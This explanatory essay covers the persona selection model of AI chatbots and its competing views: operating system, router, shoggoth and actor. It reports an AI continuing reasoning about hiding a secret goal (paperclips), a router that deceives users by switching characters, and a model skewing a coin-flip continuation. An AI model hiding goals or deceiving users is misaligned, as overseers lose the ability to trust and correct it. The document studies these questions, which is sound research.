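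A model could keep all its knowledge of people and still fail the second condition. If a company then trained it only to control factory equipment, it might encode how a friend feels when someone lets them down, but that task wouldn't require a human-like character.

Even when all three conditions hold, the Assistant may not resemble any particular person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the worry that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, with values that nobody chose. The combination might not be humanlike even if every fragment was. The paper proposes shaping the character from the start of pretraining instead.

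Some of the fragments come from fictional machines. In one test, Anthropic researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal, and the model's continuation gave making paperclips as the goal. That goal is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. The theory easily explains this result, but here the Assistant resembles a character from stories about AI more than a person.

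### Whether the Assistant accounts for everything

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what else might be involved. The operating system view is at one end of the range. In this view, the model is like a computer running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The computer has no goals of its own, so any behavior that seems goal-directed comes from the Assistant or another character.

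The shoggoth cartoon illustrates the view at the other end, that the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. If so, someone could understand the Assistant perfectly and still fail to predict what the model would do in an unusual situation.

The router view falls between these, and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a company trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a well-informed character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. With the switch, the system deceives the user although neither character is dishonest. The model would still encode the results, and studying either character alone would not reveal why the model withheld them.

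In an actor view, another human-like character plays the Assistant, possibly for its own reasons. Alternatively, the model may be writing a whole story in which the Assistant starts out helpful and later becomes corrupt because such stories follow that pattern.

Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against the strongest form of the shoggoth view, because the model showed no sign of goals that persist when the Assistant is absent.

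A coin-flip experiment had a more puzzling result. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who would flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to work out how much poison to put in a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

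Across 50 versions of the message that varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each, the model again favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each outcome a probability of around 50%, as a good predictor should.

The unfinished message in this experiment belonged to the user, so the Assistant was not speaking. The post-trained model is therefore no longer purely a predictor of text, and the Assistant's preferences affect more than what the Assistant says. Each view can still explain the result. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired those preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. The model might also have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think observations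 like this one do much to show which explanation is right.

The theory fits so many outcomes that it is hard to refute. It would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance how much leakage the operating system view allows. The forum post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the theory to common safety training methods and notes that what each method achieves depends on how much of the model's behaviour the character explains. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that selecting a helpful and harmless character takes little training, but considers it risky for Anthropic to rely on this for much more capable systems.

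Marks and colleagues think their theory could become much less useful as post-training increases. If post-training can teach new abilities, much more of it gives a model more chances to develop goals that belong to no character. They think this is most likely where no human character offers a useful starting point, as when a system handles data from industrial sensors or runs hundreds of factories at once. Companies greatly increased post-training during 2025, but it seemed to Marks and colleagues that the theory predicted chatbots' behaviour as well at the end of the year as at the beginning.

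They also describe how training data could tie later models to a familiar character. Each new model is trained on text about earlier chatbots, including transcripts of their replies, and learns from it what an AI assistant is like. Later Assistants may therefore stay consistent and recognisable, but resemble earlier chatbots more than they resemble people.
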